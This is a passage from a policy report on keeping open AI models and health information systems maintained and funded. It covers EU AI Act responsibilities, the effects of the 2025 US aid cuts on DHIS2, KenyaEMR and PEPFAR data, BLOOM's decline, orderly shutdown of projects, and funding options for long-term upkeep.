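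The threshold is easy to apply, and it spares small companies paperwork meant for large developers. But it measures the size of a change, not its effect on safety. Cao and colleagues made each of their LoRA versions with only 1,600 examples, and some complied with dozens of times as many harmful requests as the original model.

The Act's rules for finished systems fill part of this gap. A company that turns Apertus into a tool for diagnosing patients is the provider of that tool, however little it trained the model. If the tool counts as high-risk, as medical devices that need an outside assessment do, the company must manage risks, keep records, arrange human oversight and monitor the tool in use. Anyone who gives an existing low-risk system a high-risk purpose, or substantially modifies a high-risk system, also becomes its provider. European law therefore usually makes someone responsible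 for a medical product, but not for a derivative that a developer uploads for others to build on.

The Act also excuses most makers of open models from supplying technical documents to companies that build on those models. This exemption matters little for Apertus, whose makers publish far more than the law requires. But a company that builds on an open-weight model with secret training data has less information for assessing its own product.

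### A health ministry outside the EU

The AI Act generally does not apply to a health ministry in Malawi that runs a model for its own clinics. The ministry has to rely on national law, and its medicines regulator may have no one who can assess medical software. If the ministry accepted the use policy, it has promised to protect two Swiss universities from legal claims, although they would probably struggle to enforce that promise against a foreign government. A harmed patient can complain to the clinic or the ministry, but the ministry has no contract that would let it demand a correction from the developers in Lausanne.

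A ministry that starts from a derivative has even less to rely on. The original model's maker excludes liability, and the derivative's maker usually does too. EPFLiGHT tells anyone planning to use its medical model in practice to carry out an independent safety evaluation first. This is sensible, but it leaves the most demanding work to the organisation with the fewest specialists. Stinckwich and colleagues propose responsibility maps for this situation. A map would at least show the ministry which jobs nobody upstream has agreed to do.

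Responsibility should be clearer during the planned trials in Tanzania than in ordinary use, because a clinical trial normally has a named sponsor, approval from an ethics committee and rules for reporting harm. If the tool works well, clinics may want to keep using it after the trial, but these protections will end unless the health ministry and EPFL agree on something to replace them.

A ministry can create some of the missing duties by contract. If it hires a company or a local HISP group to adapt a model, it can require the contractor to hand over the training examples, repeat the safety tests in the local language after each change, and correct serious faults within a fixed time. It can also follow DHIS2's example and leave the model's weights unchanged as long as instructions and retrieval are good enough. This approach works best in English or French. The model may need fine-tuning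 before it is useful in Chichewa or Twi, languages in which safety training carries over least well and few people can test the result.

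## What happens when funding stops

A ministry's contract with a group that adapts and tests its model lasts only as long as someone pays for it. In 2025 cuts to United States foreign aid disrupted many such arrangements in health. President Trump ordered a 90-day freeze on foreign aid on 20 January, and an order to stop work followed within days. The government's aid agency, USAID, effectively closed on 1 July. By August the government had ended about 86 per cent of the agency's nearly 6,200 awards, according to *Analyzing USAID Program Disruptions* (Godbole, 2025).

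Some health data systems stopped within hours or weeks because someone switched off a server or dismissed the only people who could approve access. Others kept running but began to lose the staff, internet connections and updates they needed.

### What went dark at once

PEPFAR, the US HIV programme, supports treatment for more than 20 million people in over 50 countries. Its partners recorded results for each clinic in DATIM, a database built on DHIS2. On Monday 27 January 2025, officials around the world learned by email that PEPFAR's data systems would close at 6 p.m. Washington time, about three hours later, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Raw Story's *Trump moves to stop Bush-era AIDS relief program that saved millions*. The email would have reached Nairobi at about 11 p.m. The closure cut off access to the data, the reports and the tools for analysing them.

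Part of the system soon came back when a waiver in February allowed PEPFAR to use the parts of its central platform needed to monitor patients and manage programmes, as Godbole explains. Outsiders waited much longer for data. PEPFAR used to publish figures four times a year, but its first official release after the freeze came on 17 April 2026 and covered only the last quarter of the 2025 financial year. On its website, PEPFAR blamed the missing three quarters on programme interruptions, reporting problems and changed priorities, Steenhuysen reported.

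Such a gap in the data is hard to repair afterwards. If a clinic reports no new HIV diagnoses for three months, it may have stopped testing, or it may have lost the clerk who filled in the form. *PEPFAR Program Status*, by the American AIDS research foundation amfAR, warns that national totals include both kinds of clinic. amfAR therefore sorted clinics by how consistently they had reported, using a fuller data set that PEPFAR accidentally released in January 2026.

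The State Department stressed that the April figures showed barely any fall in the number of people on treatment. But an amfAR analyst calculated from the same figures that new diagnoses had dropped by 13 per cent at sites without interruptions and by almost 30 per cent at sites with them, according to The Public's Radio's *Two startlingly different views on long-awaited data on America's anti-HIV efforts*. With the usual quarterly reports, health workers might have spotted the drop in diagnoses in time to act.

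Kenya's health ministry lost access to patient records in March 2025. The ministry managed KenyaEMR, the national version of OpenMRS, but a USAID-funded partner organisation ran the server, as the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data explains. On 28 March, civil society groups told the country's data protection office that clinics nationwide had gone back to paper registers. The office opened an investigation, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Data Protection Office Begins Probe*.

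The ministry denied that the aid freeze had affected patient data and said the data was on its own servers. But its report of 10 March had listed KenyaEMR among several platforms with "maintenance gaps and technology shortages". *Duale wants health data moved to local servers* (Muchangi, 2025) reported in June that officials in the HIV programme still did not have full access.

In December 2025 the ministry said it had brought KenyaEMR and the national systems for immunisation, blood, tuberculosis and malaria under government hosting (Njaaga, 2025, *Oluga*). By May 2026 KenyaEMR was running in more than 2,300 facilities, supported by Amazon cloud equipment that the consulting firm Palladium had installed in Kenya (Njaaga, 2026, *Cloud push to keep patient data local reaches thousands of health facilities*). This equipment keeps the data in the country and makes the system faster. But managing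 it still depends on Amazon's wider network, so two foreign companies, Amazon and Palladium, could still affect whether the records stay available.

The Demographic and Health Surveys lost their main funder after four decades. These household surveys give many poorer countries their best figures on subjects such as child deaths and contraception. The US government cancelled a $236.8 million contract with ICF, the company that runs them, and halted more than two dozen surveys in progress, according to Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*.

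The results of earlier surveys still existed, but many researchers could not get them. Anyone who wanted the full data had to apply, and from late January 2025 the American staff could not approve new users or requests, as *When health data go dark* describes. The separate Data Rescue Project saved summary figures and map data, but not everything researchers needed.

In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave the programme a three-year emergency grant. The grant pays for the website and archive to stay open and helps to complete some surveys, and new researchers can register again. The US government may also return as a smaller funder. *New State Department Funding Opportunity on Population-Based Surveys and Surveillance* describes a call for proposals that offers up to 80 million dollars over five years and mentions the programme's surveys by name. Even if the programme received all of it, that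 would be about a third of the value of the cancelled five-year contract.

### Which systems stayed online

After the cuts began, the HISP Centre in Oslo asked its local groups about the national DHIS2 systems. DHIS2 reported in April 2025 that all of them were still online, though some had gaps. In a few places, for example, tuberculosis data stopped coming in because US projects had paid the people who collected it.

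A February survey by the Health Data Collaborative, a partnership of international health organisations, found a much worse situation. It received 79 responses from 37 countries. Only 33.3 per cent of the systems reported were fully operational, and 69.7 per cent had disruptions to data management and reporting.

Two other sources help explain the difference. WHO's *The impact of suspensions and reductions in health official development assistance* (2025) collected the views of the agency's country offices in March. Sachathep's *Sustaining Gains for M&E of HIV Service Delivery* (2025), a presentation to a network of national HIV programmes, gives figures from the countries' own systems.

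| Source | Who or what it covers | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HISP Centre | Local HISP groups | All national DHIS2 systems online, some with gaps | DHIS2's own maker asked its partners and gave no results by country |
| Health Data Collaborative | 79 respondents in 37 countries | 33.3% of systems fully operational | 90% of respondents came from outside government |
| WHO | 65 WHO country offices | 45% reported disruption to routine health information systems, 32% to electronic records | Opinions of WHO staff, which nobody checked against data |
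| Sachathep | Nine countries' reporting records to March 2025 | More clinics failed to report in only a few countries | Few countries, and only the first weeks after the cuts |

Both surveys could be accurate, because they covered different sets of systems. The HISP Centre asked only about national systems, while the Health Data Collaborative's respondents could describe any system they worked with. Many were probably using databases set up for one aid project, which were the most likely to close. For example, a charity in Uganda could lose its project database while the ministry's DHIS2 kept running.

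Sachathep's figures are the best check on the HISP Centre's claim because they measure the reports received from clinics, and a server can be online while nobody enters any data. In most of the nine countries, the share of clinics that failed to report hardly changed. In one, it rose from around 4 per cent during 2024 to 10 per cent by March 2025, a real but limited loss. The same presentation mentions complete shutdowns of some electronic record systems, so national totals were disrupted less than patients' records.

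Kenya is a possible exception to the HISP Centre's finding. UNAIDS's *Impact of US funding cuts on HIV programmes in Kenya* (2025) reported in April that the totals in the national DHIS2 system were not accessible. UNAIDS was relying on media reports, which may have confused DHIS2 with KenyaEMR. Settling the matter would require checking with the ministry's technicians.

WHO also began a dedicated survey of digital health systems in February 2025, with a public call titled *Share Your Insights*. The survey asked people who work with these systems about money and technical support. WHO had not published the results by April and does not appear to have done so since.

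### Why some systems survived

DATIM and the national systems all ran on DHIS2, so the choice of software does not explain which systems survived. The US government owned DATIM and could close it with one email. A ministry that runs DHIS2 on its own server, with its own staff, does not depend on Washington to keep it running. Devex's *The aid collapse is a stress test for locally built health tech* describes most digital health systems in poorer countries as rented rather than owned.

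People who have studied the crisis usually credit local staff, domestic hosting and daily use by the ministry for keeping systems running. But all three could also be signs of a richer or better organised state, which might have kept its systems running without them.

The best evidence on how a country's wealth affects what happens when funding stops comes from national statistical offices. In 2025 the UN's Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys asked them about their budgets, and 65 gave usable answers. Its report, *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025), found that all 11 offices in low-income countries had lost funding, compared with 64 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 61 per cent in upper-middle-income ones. More than three-quarters of the affected surveys in upper-middle-income countries were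 continuing, but only about a third in the other two groups.

A country's wealth therefore matters, at least for household surveys, which need new money each time for interviewers and transport. Its effect is less clear for routine reporting systems, which cost less to keep going. The ministry in Uganda, a low-income country, said that DHIS2 had remained resilient despite the cuts. Kenya is richer and has strong data protection laws and experienced programmers, but it still lost access to its patient records.

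Kenya also shows that the total amount of aid lost does not reliably predict which systems will fail. According to Godbole, awards still active in August 2025 accounted for most of the money USAID had planned to spend on HIV in Kenya that year. But the records had become inaccessible because they depended on one partner's server. If the HISP Centre was right that the national DHIS2 system stayed online, national wealth cannot explain why the two systems had different outcomes, because both were in Kenya under the same ministry.

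Control of the server is thus the best-supported explanation for the sudden failures. Staffing also had a direct effect, since tuberculosis data stopped where the people collecting it lost their pay. The effect of daily use is harder to isolate, because a ministry that needs vaccination figures every month will probably also give the system its best technicians and a reliable server.

Domestic funding can also be cut. Of the 45 statistical offices that had lost funding, 71 per cent reported cuts by their own governments. A ministry that pays its own technicians is protected from policy changes in Washington, but a budget crisis at home can still threaten their pay.

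The test was also incomplete, because the aid cuts did not close the HISP Centre in Oslo, and national teams could still get help and new versions from it. They might have managed for a year without the centre, but they have not had to.

### Losses that take longer to appear

The HISP Centre asked its questions only weeks after the cuts, too early to see whether the national systems would deteriorate. Suppose a ministry installed version 40 of DHIS2 in mid-2023 and then lost the people who could upgrade it. In April 2025 the system would have been online and fully supported. A little over a year later, it would have looked the same to clinic staff, but regular support for that version was ending.

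Some of the early damage was outside the software. Some internet connections that USAID had paid for at clinics in Zambia stopped working. Staff told researchers that entering patient records had become harder, and one facility struggled to send its reports on time, according to *The perceived impacts of United States foreign development assistance reductions*. Late reports are of little use in an outbreak, yet a list of failed systems does not include slow connections.

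Organisations also tend to protect current work at the expense of future work. Of the areas the UN task force asked about, modernisation suffered most, with a third of affected statistical offices reporting severe harm. Ministries that cut training and testing in the same way may have no trouble for a while, then find that nobody can move the system to a new version.

Few governments seem to have taken full responsibility for systems that donors used to support. When WHO asked its country offices how governments were coping, 43 per cent said the government had strengthened ties with other donors. Only 17 per cent reported more government money for health information, and 12 per cent said the government was taking over donor-supported systems. These answers came in the first months, when a new donor was the quickest remedy, so the figures may have improved since.

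Evidence from 2026 is still too thin to show how far the national systems have declined. *A Year After USAID* (Powell and Badiee, 2026) describes Kenya's and Zambia's loss of access to important health data as temporary, but reports that in Ethiopia the cuts suspended information systems for livestock and for diseases that pass from animals to people. It also reports that governments are putting more emphasis on local hosting and ownership. The paper is a general review by two organisations that work on development data, and it does not record which version each ministry runs or how many technicians it has left.

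Restoring funding does not quickly replace the staff who were lost. Congress still approved 4.8 billion dollars for PEPFAR in 2026, close to earlier levels, according to KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2025). The State Department took over the remaining work but reportedly created only 50 positions for it, compared with the 783 people USAID had employed on global health. New officials can read the contracts, but they will find it hard to learn why a country counts its patients in an unusual way.

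New funding can also create new dependence. *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test* (Munga and Mosero, 2026) examines an agreement under which the United States would fund Kenyan health programmes and gain access to Kenya's health information systems. Later payments would depend on meeting agreed targets, and the data would be used to check whether they had been met. Kenya's High Court has suspended the agreement while it considers whether the deal breaks Kenyan privacy laws.

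### What remains of an abandoned model

An open model is better protected than DATIM against a sudden shutdown, since nobody can switch off the copies people have already downloaded. Because those copies keep working, users may not notice that the team behind the model has gone.

| Part of the service | What happens without a team | When users are likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | They keep working, with the same faults | Perhaps never |
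| Hosted service | It closes, or another host continues it | At once |
| Corrections and new knowledge | They stop | When the model gives a wrong or outdated answer |
| Deletion requests | They go unanswered | When someone complains |
| Contact for safety reports | Nobody reads the messages | When someone reports a fault |
| Code for running the model | It works until other software changes | At the next upgrade |

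Hosting and maintenance can end separately. Public AI could keep its Apertus chat service running after the Swiss team dissolved, or close it while the team carried on. A user who sees the chat working may wrongly assume that someone is still correcting the model.

Healthy projects sometimes release late, as Apertus has, so a missed release does not clearly show that a project has lost its funding. If the Swiss team lost its funding and announced nothing, a hospital might reasonably wait a year before concluding that no update was coming.

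Some duties would remain after the team disbanded. EPFL and ETH Zurich are permanent institutions, so someone who wanted her details removed from the Apertus training data could still write to them. But without the team, a university lawyer could not prepare a cleaned data set or retrain the model. With a consortium such as EuroLLM, she might first have to find out which member was responsible.

The archive of the Demographic and Health Surveys also shows that access can depend on staff. Anyone can copy Apertus's weights, but a project that requires people to apply for its training data needs someone to answer the applications. If that person leaves, whoever takes over the model may be unable to rebuild it, even though every file still exists.

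### BLOOM after its project ended

BLOOM is an early example of a large, publicly supported model whose project has ended. More than a thousand researchers took part in BigScience, a year-long workshop that the company Hugging Face organised with French public computing centres. In 2022 they trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a state supercomputer near Paris, using computing time worth about three million euros. The model has 176 billion parameters and covers 46 human languages, including Chichewa, for which it had very little training text.

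BLOOM is a milder case than a funder suddenly withdrawing, because its organisers had planned a temporary project. They had time to publish the weights, several smaller versions and detailed papers. In November 2022, participants added BLOOMZ, a version trained to follow instructions. BLOOM had no second generation, and most participants moved on to other work.

Hugging Face has done much of the remaining upkeep by storing BLOOM's files and keeping the model's code in its Transformers library. This keeps the model usable but does not add newer information to it. For example, BLOOM's training ended more than a year before WHO recommended a second malaria vaccine in October 2023. A clinic could supply the new guidance with each question, but it would still be relying on a model that nobody is improving.

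Developers who wanted a current model soon moved away from BLOOM. The Chinese group TigerResearch built its first TigerBot models on BLOOM in 2023 and based later ones on Meta's Llama 2, which came out that summer. Even in France, Lucie, an open model released in 2025, was trained from scratch on the same supercomputer as BLOOM. By then better designs and training data were available, so starting again made sense.

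BLOOM's main users today are probably researchers, who compare newer multilingual models with it or study how such models work. Its smaller versions are suitable because they run on modest computers, and weights that never change are an advantage in scientific comparisons. A health ministry, however, needs a model that is kept up to date, so one that had adapted BLOOM for local use would have had to repeat that work on another model.

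BLOOM would have been hard for another team to take over. Its weights fill about 350 gigabytes, so running the full model takes several expensive processors. Because of privacy and copyright, BigScience also released only part of its training text, and under controlled access. A new team could have continued training from the published weights but could not easily have rebuilt the model from cleaned data.

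Apertus would be easier to continue than BLOOM, since it is fully open and less than half the size. But BLOOM was well known and had a thousand contributors and a company willing to store it, and these were not enough to produce an updated version.

### When a shared safety service nearly closed

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, one of the most important shared services that people depend on to keep software safe, nearly lost its funding in April 2025. The list gives each publicly known software flaw a reference number, so when the developers in Oslo, a hosting company and a ministry discuss a flaw in DHIS2, they can be sure they mean the same one. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the list with money from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA.

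On 15 April 2025 MITRE, which runs the CVE list of known software flaws, warned the list's board that its contract to run the list would expire the next day. If the contract had lapsed, old entries would have remained available, but new ones would eventually have stopped. The effects would have spread gradually, because hundreds of companies and other organisations can assign CVE numbers themselves. In time, though, two security tools might have listed the same flaw under different names, or missed it altogether.

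CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. Meanwhile, several board members announced a CVE Foundation that could run the list independently of any one government. The European Union opened its own database of flaws in May, and Luxembourg's computer incident centre started a numbering system that does not rely on a central body.

The CVE list continued after that extension ended in March 2026. In July, details of a serious DHIS2 flaw appeared under the number CVE-2026-55082. The alternative lists make a complete failure of the CVE list less harmful, but they also add work for a small team, which has to check whether entries in different lists describe the same problem.

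A related American service had already declined without closing. The National Vulnerability Database adds details to CVE entries, such as how serious a flaw is and which products it affects. In February 2024 its staff greatly slowed this work, and thousands of entries piled up without those details. The website stayed online, and an administrator who relied on it to decide which fixes were urgent could easily have assumed that a flaw without a score was minor.

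The programs that run open models also rely on these services, but there is no equally established list of faults in the models' behaviour. If the Apertus team disbanded, reports of dangerous answers might remain scattered across discussion pages, emails and individual hospitals.

### How to close a project in an orderly way

A team that knows its funding will end can spare its users most of the trouble PEPFAR's partners had. It needs to announce the date, publish a final, tested version, name a successor and warn people who find the model later.

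A year's notice would be a sensible minimum, because ministries usually set their budgets once a year and need time to choose another model, repeat any fine-tuning and test the result. The announcement should give separate dates for the end of new features, safety corrections, hosting and replies to users. A team might, for example, stop adding languages in January but keep correcting dangerous answers until December.

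The last version should add as little as possible, because new abilities can bring new faults. The team should fix known problems, deal with outstanding deletion requests and repeat its safety tests. It should also make sure that standard software can run the weights. If the Swiss team had closed just after releasing Apertus 1.5, its users would have been left with the modified copies of Transformers and vLLM as well as the model.

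Along with the weights, the team should publish its tests, its training examples where privacy law allows, and a list of the faults it could not correct. The list may help a hospital more than another small improvement in the model would, because staff can use it to block the affected topics or choose a different tool.

A successor has to agree to the job and have the means to do it. It also needs control of the download page, the security mailbox and any private fault reports. The email addresses of people who registered to download the model may be harder to transfer, because those people gave them to the original team. Before it closes, that team could instead ask them to join the successor's mailing list.

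If no laboratory can afford to retrain the model, a university or library could act as caretaker. It would keep the files and warnings available, pass on reports of serious faults and maintain the code for running the weights. The caretaker must state that it will not correct the model, or users may expect it to.

Keeping copies in several places is easier than finding a full successor. In May 2026, The DHS Program (2026) invited institutions to host backup copies of its survey archive because the archive relied on one funder and one operator. Researchers had proposed a similar approach, "intentional redundancy", a few months earlier, according to *The Demographic and Health Survey (DHS) Program*. Backups of an open model should include the training data and code as well as the weights, and at least one should be stored outside Hugging Face.

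The warning that a model is no longer maintained should be at the top of its download page, where new users will see it before the benchmark scores. It should give the dates of the last correction and the model's knowledge cutoff, list the most serious known faults, and name a maintained alternative. A link to an old announcement is not enough, because someone may first find the model through a search years later.

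Removing the weights would stop some new users from choosing an abandoned model. But it would also prevent a clinic from reinstalling a version it had tested, and researchers from checking old results. People who already had copies could still share them without the warning. Removal therefore makes sense mainly when the model has a fault so serious that nobody should start using it.

All this takes staff when they are looking for other jobs. If closing a model took three engineers six months, at 150,000 francs each a year, their work would cost 225,000 francs, plus computing for the final training and tests. A project can set that sum aside in its first budget but probably cannot raise it after the last grant ends.

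## Ways to pay for long-term upkeep

Keeping a model safe costs money every year for as long as people use it, but most of the grants that fund open models and health software have an end date. Shutting down a model properly is a one-time expense.

### What the projects cost

Partners have put almost 130 million dollars into the DHIS2 platform since 2010, according to the HISP Centre, or about 8 million a year on average, though the amount has varied widely. The HISP Centre's *HISP Strategy* puts their combined investment for 2022 at more than 21 million dollars, which paid for both developing the software and helping countries use it. The partners included Norad (Norway's aid agency), the Gates Foundation, the Global Fund (which finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria), the vaccine alliance Gavi, and two US government bodies, PEPFAR and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.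 DHIS2 (2025) lists neither US body among the participants at its funders' meeting in Oslo in September 2025.

These totals do not show the cost of maintaining the core software alone. The centre may not have an exact figure either, since its strategy for 2026 to 2028 includes introducing accounts that break down costs by activity.

The central organisation of OpenMRS is far smaller. In the year to June 2021 it spent $434,248, took in $299,561 and reported no employees, according to Cause IQ, which compiles the tax filings of American non-profits. Holdings' *Openmrs Inc* gives a revenue of $1.6 million but no year. These accounts omit much of the cost of OpenMRS because partner organisations pay their own programmers.

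The main published figure for Apertus is for computing. Swisscom reported at the launch that the Swiss supercomputing centre had put more than 10 million GPU-hours, worth about 15 million dollars, into Apertus and research on more specialised models. The ETH Board, which oversees the two universities, also contributed, as did outside partners, most notably Swisscom. The announcement gives no amounts in francs.

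The budgets of OLMo and OpenEuroLLM are clearer. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation committed 75 million dollars and Nvidia committed 77 million, partly in equipment, to a five-year project in which the Allen Institute for AI, OLMo's developer, builds open models for scientists. That is about 30 million dollars a year until 2030. OpenEuroLLM has 37.4 million euros for the three years ending in January 2028. The European Union pays 20.6 million of that.

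None of these model budgets separates building new models from maintaining published ones. Maintaining Apertus might cost roughly $5 million a year. This assumes one update a year like version 1.5, whose main training runs used about $3 million worth of computing, plus ten engineers at $150,000 each and $500,000 for outside testers, clinicians and translators. The cost could be higher because the team has promised two releases a year.

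Several arrangements could cover at least part of such a bill.

| Arrangement | Who pays | For how long | What it buys | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project grant | Aid agencies, foundations, research funders | Usually two to five years | A defined tool, model or study | It ends while people still use the result |
| Country contributions | Ministries, or donors on their behalf | Year by year | Work on the shared core | Users decline to pay |
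| Public maintenance fund | One government | Six to 24 months per contract | Repairs, security work, better tools | Nobody renews the contract |
| Pooled international fund | Several governments and foundations | Pledges of a few years | Whatever the members agree on | A large member leaves |
| Commercial contracts | Companies that depend on the product | One or more years | Support for paying customers | Other users' needs come last |
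| Endowment | Donors, once | Indefinitely | Whatever the yearly income covers | Costs rise faster than income |

### Project grants

A project grant pays for a defined piece of work by a set date. For example, the World Diabetes Foundation's *Strengthening Routine National Data on Diabetes Risk and Care* describes a grant of 1,012,000 dollars for diabetes tools in DHIS2 between 2025 and 2031. The HISP Centre announced that in 2023 the British foundation Wellcome awarded 14.5 million pounds for work on climate and health. In August 2026, Wellcome added 4 million pounds over three years to bring the resulting tools to more countries, according to DHIS2 (2026).

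Each new tool adds maintenance work. If Wellcome's support ends in 2029, the Oslo team will have to either keep the climate app working with every new version of DHIS2 or drop it. Some grants cover more than new tools. Norad's agreement for 2024 to 2028, worth about 10 million dollars, explicitly includes maintaining the software, according to DHIS2's *Norad and HISP continue decades-long collaboration with new 5-year agreement* (2024). Part of Wellcome's 2023 money also went to DHIS2's core development.

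Funders prefer new features partly because they can put their name on them. In interview notes that UNICEF published, a Norad official says funders tend to "plant their flag on successes", which discourages other funders. A foundation can announce that it paid for a climate app, but it has little to announce when it pays for security work and no incidents occur.

OpenRefine, a free program for cleaning up messy data, has run into funders' preference for well-defined technical work with milestones. Late in 2025, its small team had enough money to last until the end of April 2026, according to OpenRefine's *Funding Opportunities 2025* (2025). A general developer, who would fix problems that nobody can list in advance, would cost 140,000 to 160,000 dollars a year. OpenRefine's *2026 Funding Update and Budget Direction* (2026) concluded that the project was increasingly unlikely to raise that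 sum because of this preference.

Short contracts cause similar trouble for the local groups that support DHIS2. Chaney (2023), in *Review of the Health Information Systems Programme (HISP) Model for Supporting Countries*, interviewed 26 people and gathered the views of 118 others at workshops in Bangladesh, Mali and Uganda. Participants described groups that lived from one contract to the next, sometimes worked for ministries without pay, and lost good staff they could not afford to keep. A group that needs its next contract is also in a weak position to tell a donor that a new app is a poor idea. These are opinions, but Gavi and the Global Fund commissioned the review, and it criticises the kind of funding they and other donors provide. PATH (2011), a health non-profit, had already called agencies' funding of HISP "complicated and fragmented".

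A grant can pay for upkeep if the funder includes upkeep in its terms. Digital Square supported a fellowship that trains engineers to test OpenMRS, with the University of Washington as a partner. A funder could likewise use a milestone-based contract to pay a model team to correct serious faults within 30 days and retest every release for four years, even if the work produces no new feature.

### Contributions from countries that use the software

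In May 2026 the HISP Centre introduced a voluntary yearly payment, the Shared Services Fee, for organisations that run DHIS2. Donors had moved their money towards individual countries' systems, which left a gap in funding for the shared core, DHIS2 (2026) explains. The software stays free for everyone, including those who do not pay. DHIS2 recommends these amounts in dollars for each installation in live use:

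| | Low-income country | Lower-middle | Upper-middle | High-income country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Company | 10,000 | 20,000 | 35,000 | 50,000 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 7,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |

The centre wants the fee and other paid services to cover a quarter of the cost of developing the core software by 2027. At the long-run average of 8 million dollars a year, that would be 2 million. If all 76 countries that use DHIS2 nationally each paid 10,000 dollars for one installation, they would raise 760,000 dollars. Reaching 2 million would take 200 such payments. Many countries run several installations, so the target is possible in theory, but only if most of those who could pay do so.

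The fee usefully makes the cost visible. A finance ministry that pays for DHIS2 every year knows that the health service depends on it and can plan accordingly. A line in the budget is also easier to cut than a cost nobody had noticed, though the ministry would at least be making that decision itself.

The rates rise with a country's income but not with the size of its system. Bangladesh, which has the largest DHIS2 installation in the world, would pay the same as a small country in its income group. A ministry in a low-income country with three installations would pay 15,000 dollars, perhaps while struggling to replace technicians it lost in the 2025 aid cuts. The fee sensibly excludes test servers, since a ministry without a test server is more likely to put off upgrades.

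Ministries get the same software whether or not they pay the fee, so they have an incentive to free-ride. The HISP Centre therefore offers contributors public recognition and a formal say in planning new versions, both of which it can withhold from non-contributors. Mancur Olson called such rewards selective incentives. They should appeal most to organisations with strong views about what DHIS2 needs next. But if a few wealthy agencies pay and most poor ministries do not, development may increasingly favour what the wealthy agencies want.

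Wealthy users could still be the most useful new source of money. High-income countries increasingly use DHIS2 for disease surveillance, but their purchasing rules generally make it hard for them to fund free software. Invoicing them for a service solves that problem, and one payment of 30,000 dollars brings in as much as six payments from low-income ministries.

In poorer countries, the money may come from the same donors as before. The centre developed the fee in discussion with the Global Fund and Gavi, so that ministries could include it in their grant budgets. Gavi would then pay the centre through a ministry instead of directly. The cost would appear in the country's accounts, but the core would still lose income if Gavi cut its grants.

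### Public maintenance funds

Germany pays for upkeep more directly. Its Sovereign Tech Fund, which began in 2022 and is now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, gives contracts to open-source projects that much other software depends on. The contracts are worth at least 50,000 euros, with no upper limit, and last six to 24 months.

Domenech Burin (2026), in *Measuring the Invisible*, tried to find out whether this money makes a difference. Because the fund may choose projects that were about to become busier anyway, the study had to estimate what would have happened to the funded projects without the money.

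The study covered four of the fund's earliest projects, which together have 12 repositories (online stores of a program's code and its history). The projects are curl, which transfers data in billions of devices; the main package libraries for the programming languages Python and Ruby; and tools for Fortran, a language common in scientific computing. Domenech Burin found 62 unfunded repositories of similar importance, judged by such things as how many other programs depended on them, and used a statistical method called generalized synthetic control to identify common patterns in their activity since 2015. Domenech Burin then measured how closely each funded repository had followed those patterns before its contract, and projected what its activity would have been without the funding. The estimated effect is the difference between this projection and the repository's actual activity.

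| Activity per quarter | Estimated effect of funding | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Changes saved to the code | +144% | 0.006 |
| Proposed changes | +138% | 0.038 |
| Accepted changes | +176% | 0.040 |
| New reports of faults and requests | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Reports and requests closed | +127% | 0.156 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.935 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.059 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the funding made no difference, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant. By that test, funded projects did much more work on their code, but there is no clear evidence that they closed more reports, attracted more people or published more releases. Domenech Burin concludes that the money gets existing developers to do more but doesn't relieve the shortage of maintainers.

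With only 12 repositories, the study could easily miss a real effect. Its estimate for closed reports is large but too uncertain to rely on. The result for releases deserves more attention than it gets, because most users receive a fix only when a project publishes a new version. The estimated fall of almost half narrowly misses statistical significance, but the method also tracked releases poorly in the years before the funding. Perhaps the teams were saving up work for larger releases.

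Domenech Burin works for the agency, and the four projects are a small part of the fund's 187. A better comparison would be with projects that the agency shortlisted but could not afford to fund, though these had not agreed to the use of their data. The contracts also paid for different kinds of work. The curl contract dealt with 122 known bugs, while much of the work on the Python library went into new features, so even a maintenance fund pays for some new development.

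Such a fund would probably suit the software that runs models better than the models themselves. Programs like llama.cpp resemble what the German fund already supports. A contract of a few hundred thousand euros can pay for a good deal of programming, but it would cover only a small part of a training run. A team would also have to reapply after two years at most, and the fund depends on the German federal budget.

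### Pooled international funds

If ten governments pay into one fund, a model team can survive losing one of them, and it can write one application and one report instead of ten of each. DHIS2's funders already meet every year to coordinate their plans, but each has its own agreement with the University of Oslo and can leave independently.

Pooling money from many funders protects a project only if no funder is too large to replace. Gavi draws on many governments and foundations, but after the United States withdrew its support, it was about 3 billion dollars short and planned to cut 115 full-time jobs, according to Devex's *A $3B funding shortfall leaves Gavi’s board trying to fill the gaps*. A fund for open models could limit each funder to, say, a fifth of the total. It would raise less money, but it could survive losing any one of them.

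A treaty requires the member states of CERN, the European physics laboratory, to contribute in proportion to their national income, so the laboratory does not depend on new pledges every few years. A treaty takes years to negotiate, though, and governments might hesitate to sign one for a technology that changes every few months. They could start with a five-year agreement that requires members to give a year's notice before leaving.

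### Fees from commercial users and hosts

OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts much of the traffic on the internet, shows that companies will pay for upkeep. In 2014, when researchers found the serious Heartbleed flaw in it, the project was receiving only about 2,000 dollars a year in donations. By 2025 the OpenSSL Corporation had 21 staff and earned all its revenue from commercial support contracts. When their contracts came up for renewal, 86 per cent of customers renewed. The corporation wrote more than two-thirds of the paid contributions to the code, which everyone can use.

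Banks and equipment makers buy such contracts because a fault in OpenSSL could stop their business. Few companies depend that heavily on Apertus, and an unhappy customer can switch to another model much more easily than a bank can replace its encryption.

Hosting companies such as Swisscom are the more obvious source of income for a model, since they can charge customers for access to Apertus and currently owe the Swiss universities nothing. If hosts agreed to pass on 5 per cent of their revenue from the model, they would need sales of 100 million dollars a year to cover an annual upkeep bill of 5 million. Hosts that refused could charge less than those that contributed, so the arrangement would work only if contributors got something in return, such as early access to new versions or help from the model's engineers.

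Income from customers also changes whose problems get fixed first. A Zurich insurer that pays for support will expect quick help with German contracts. A clinic in Malawi that cannot pay may wait longer for the correction of an error in Chichewa, even though that error could be more dangerous. That work would still need public or charitable funding.

### Regular reports and shared computing

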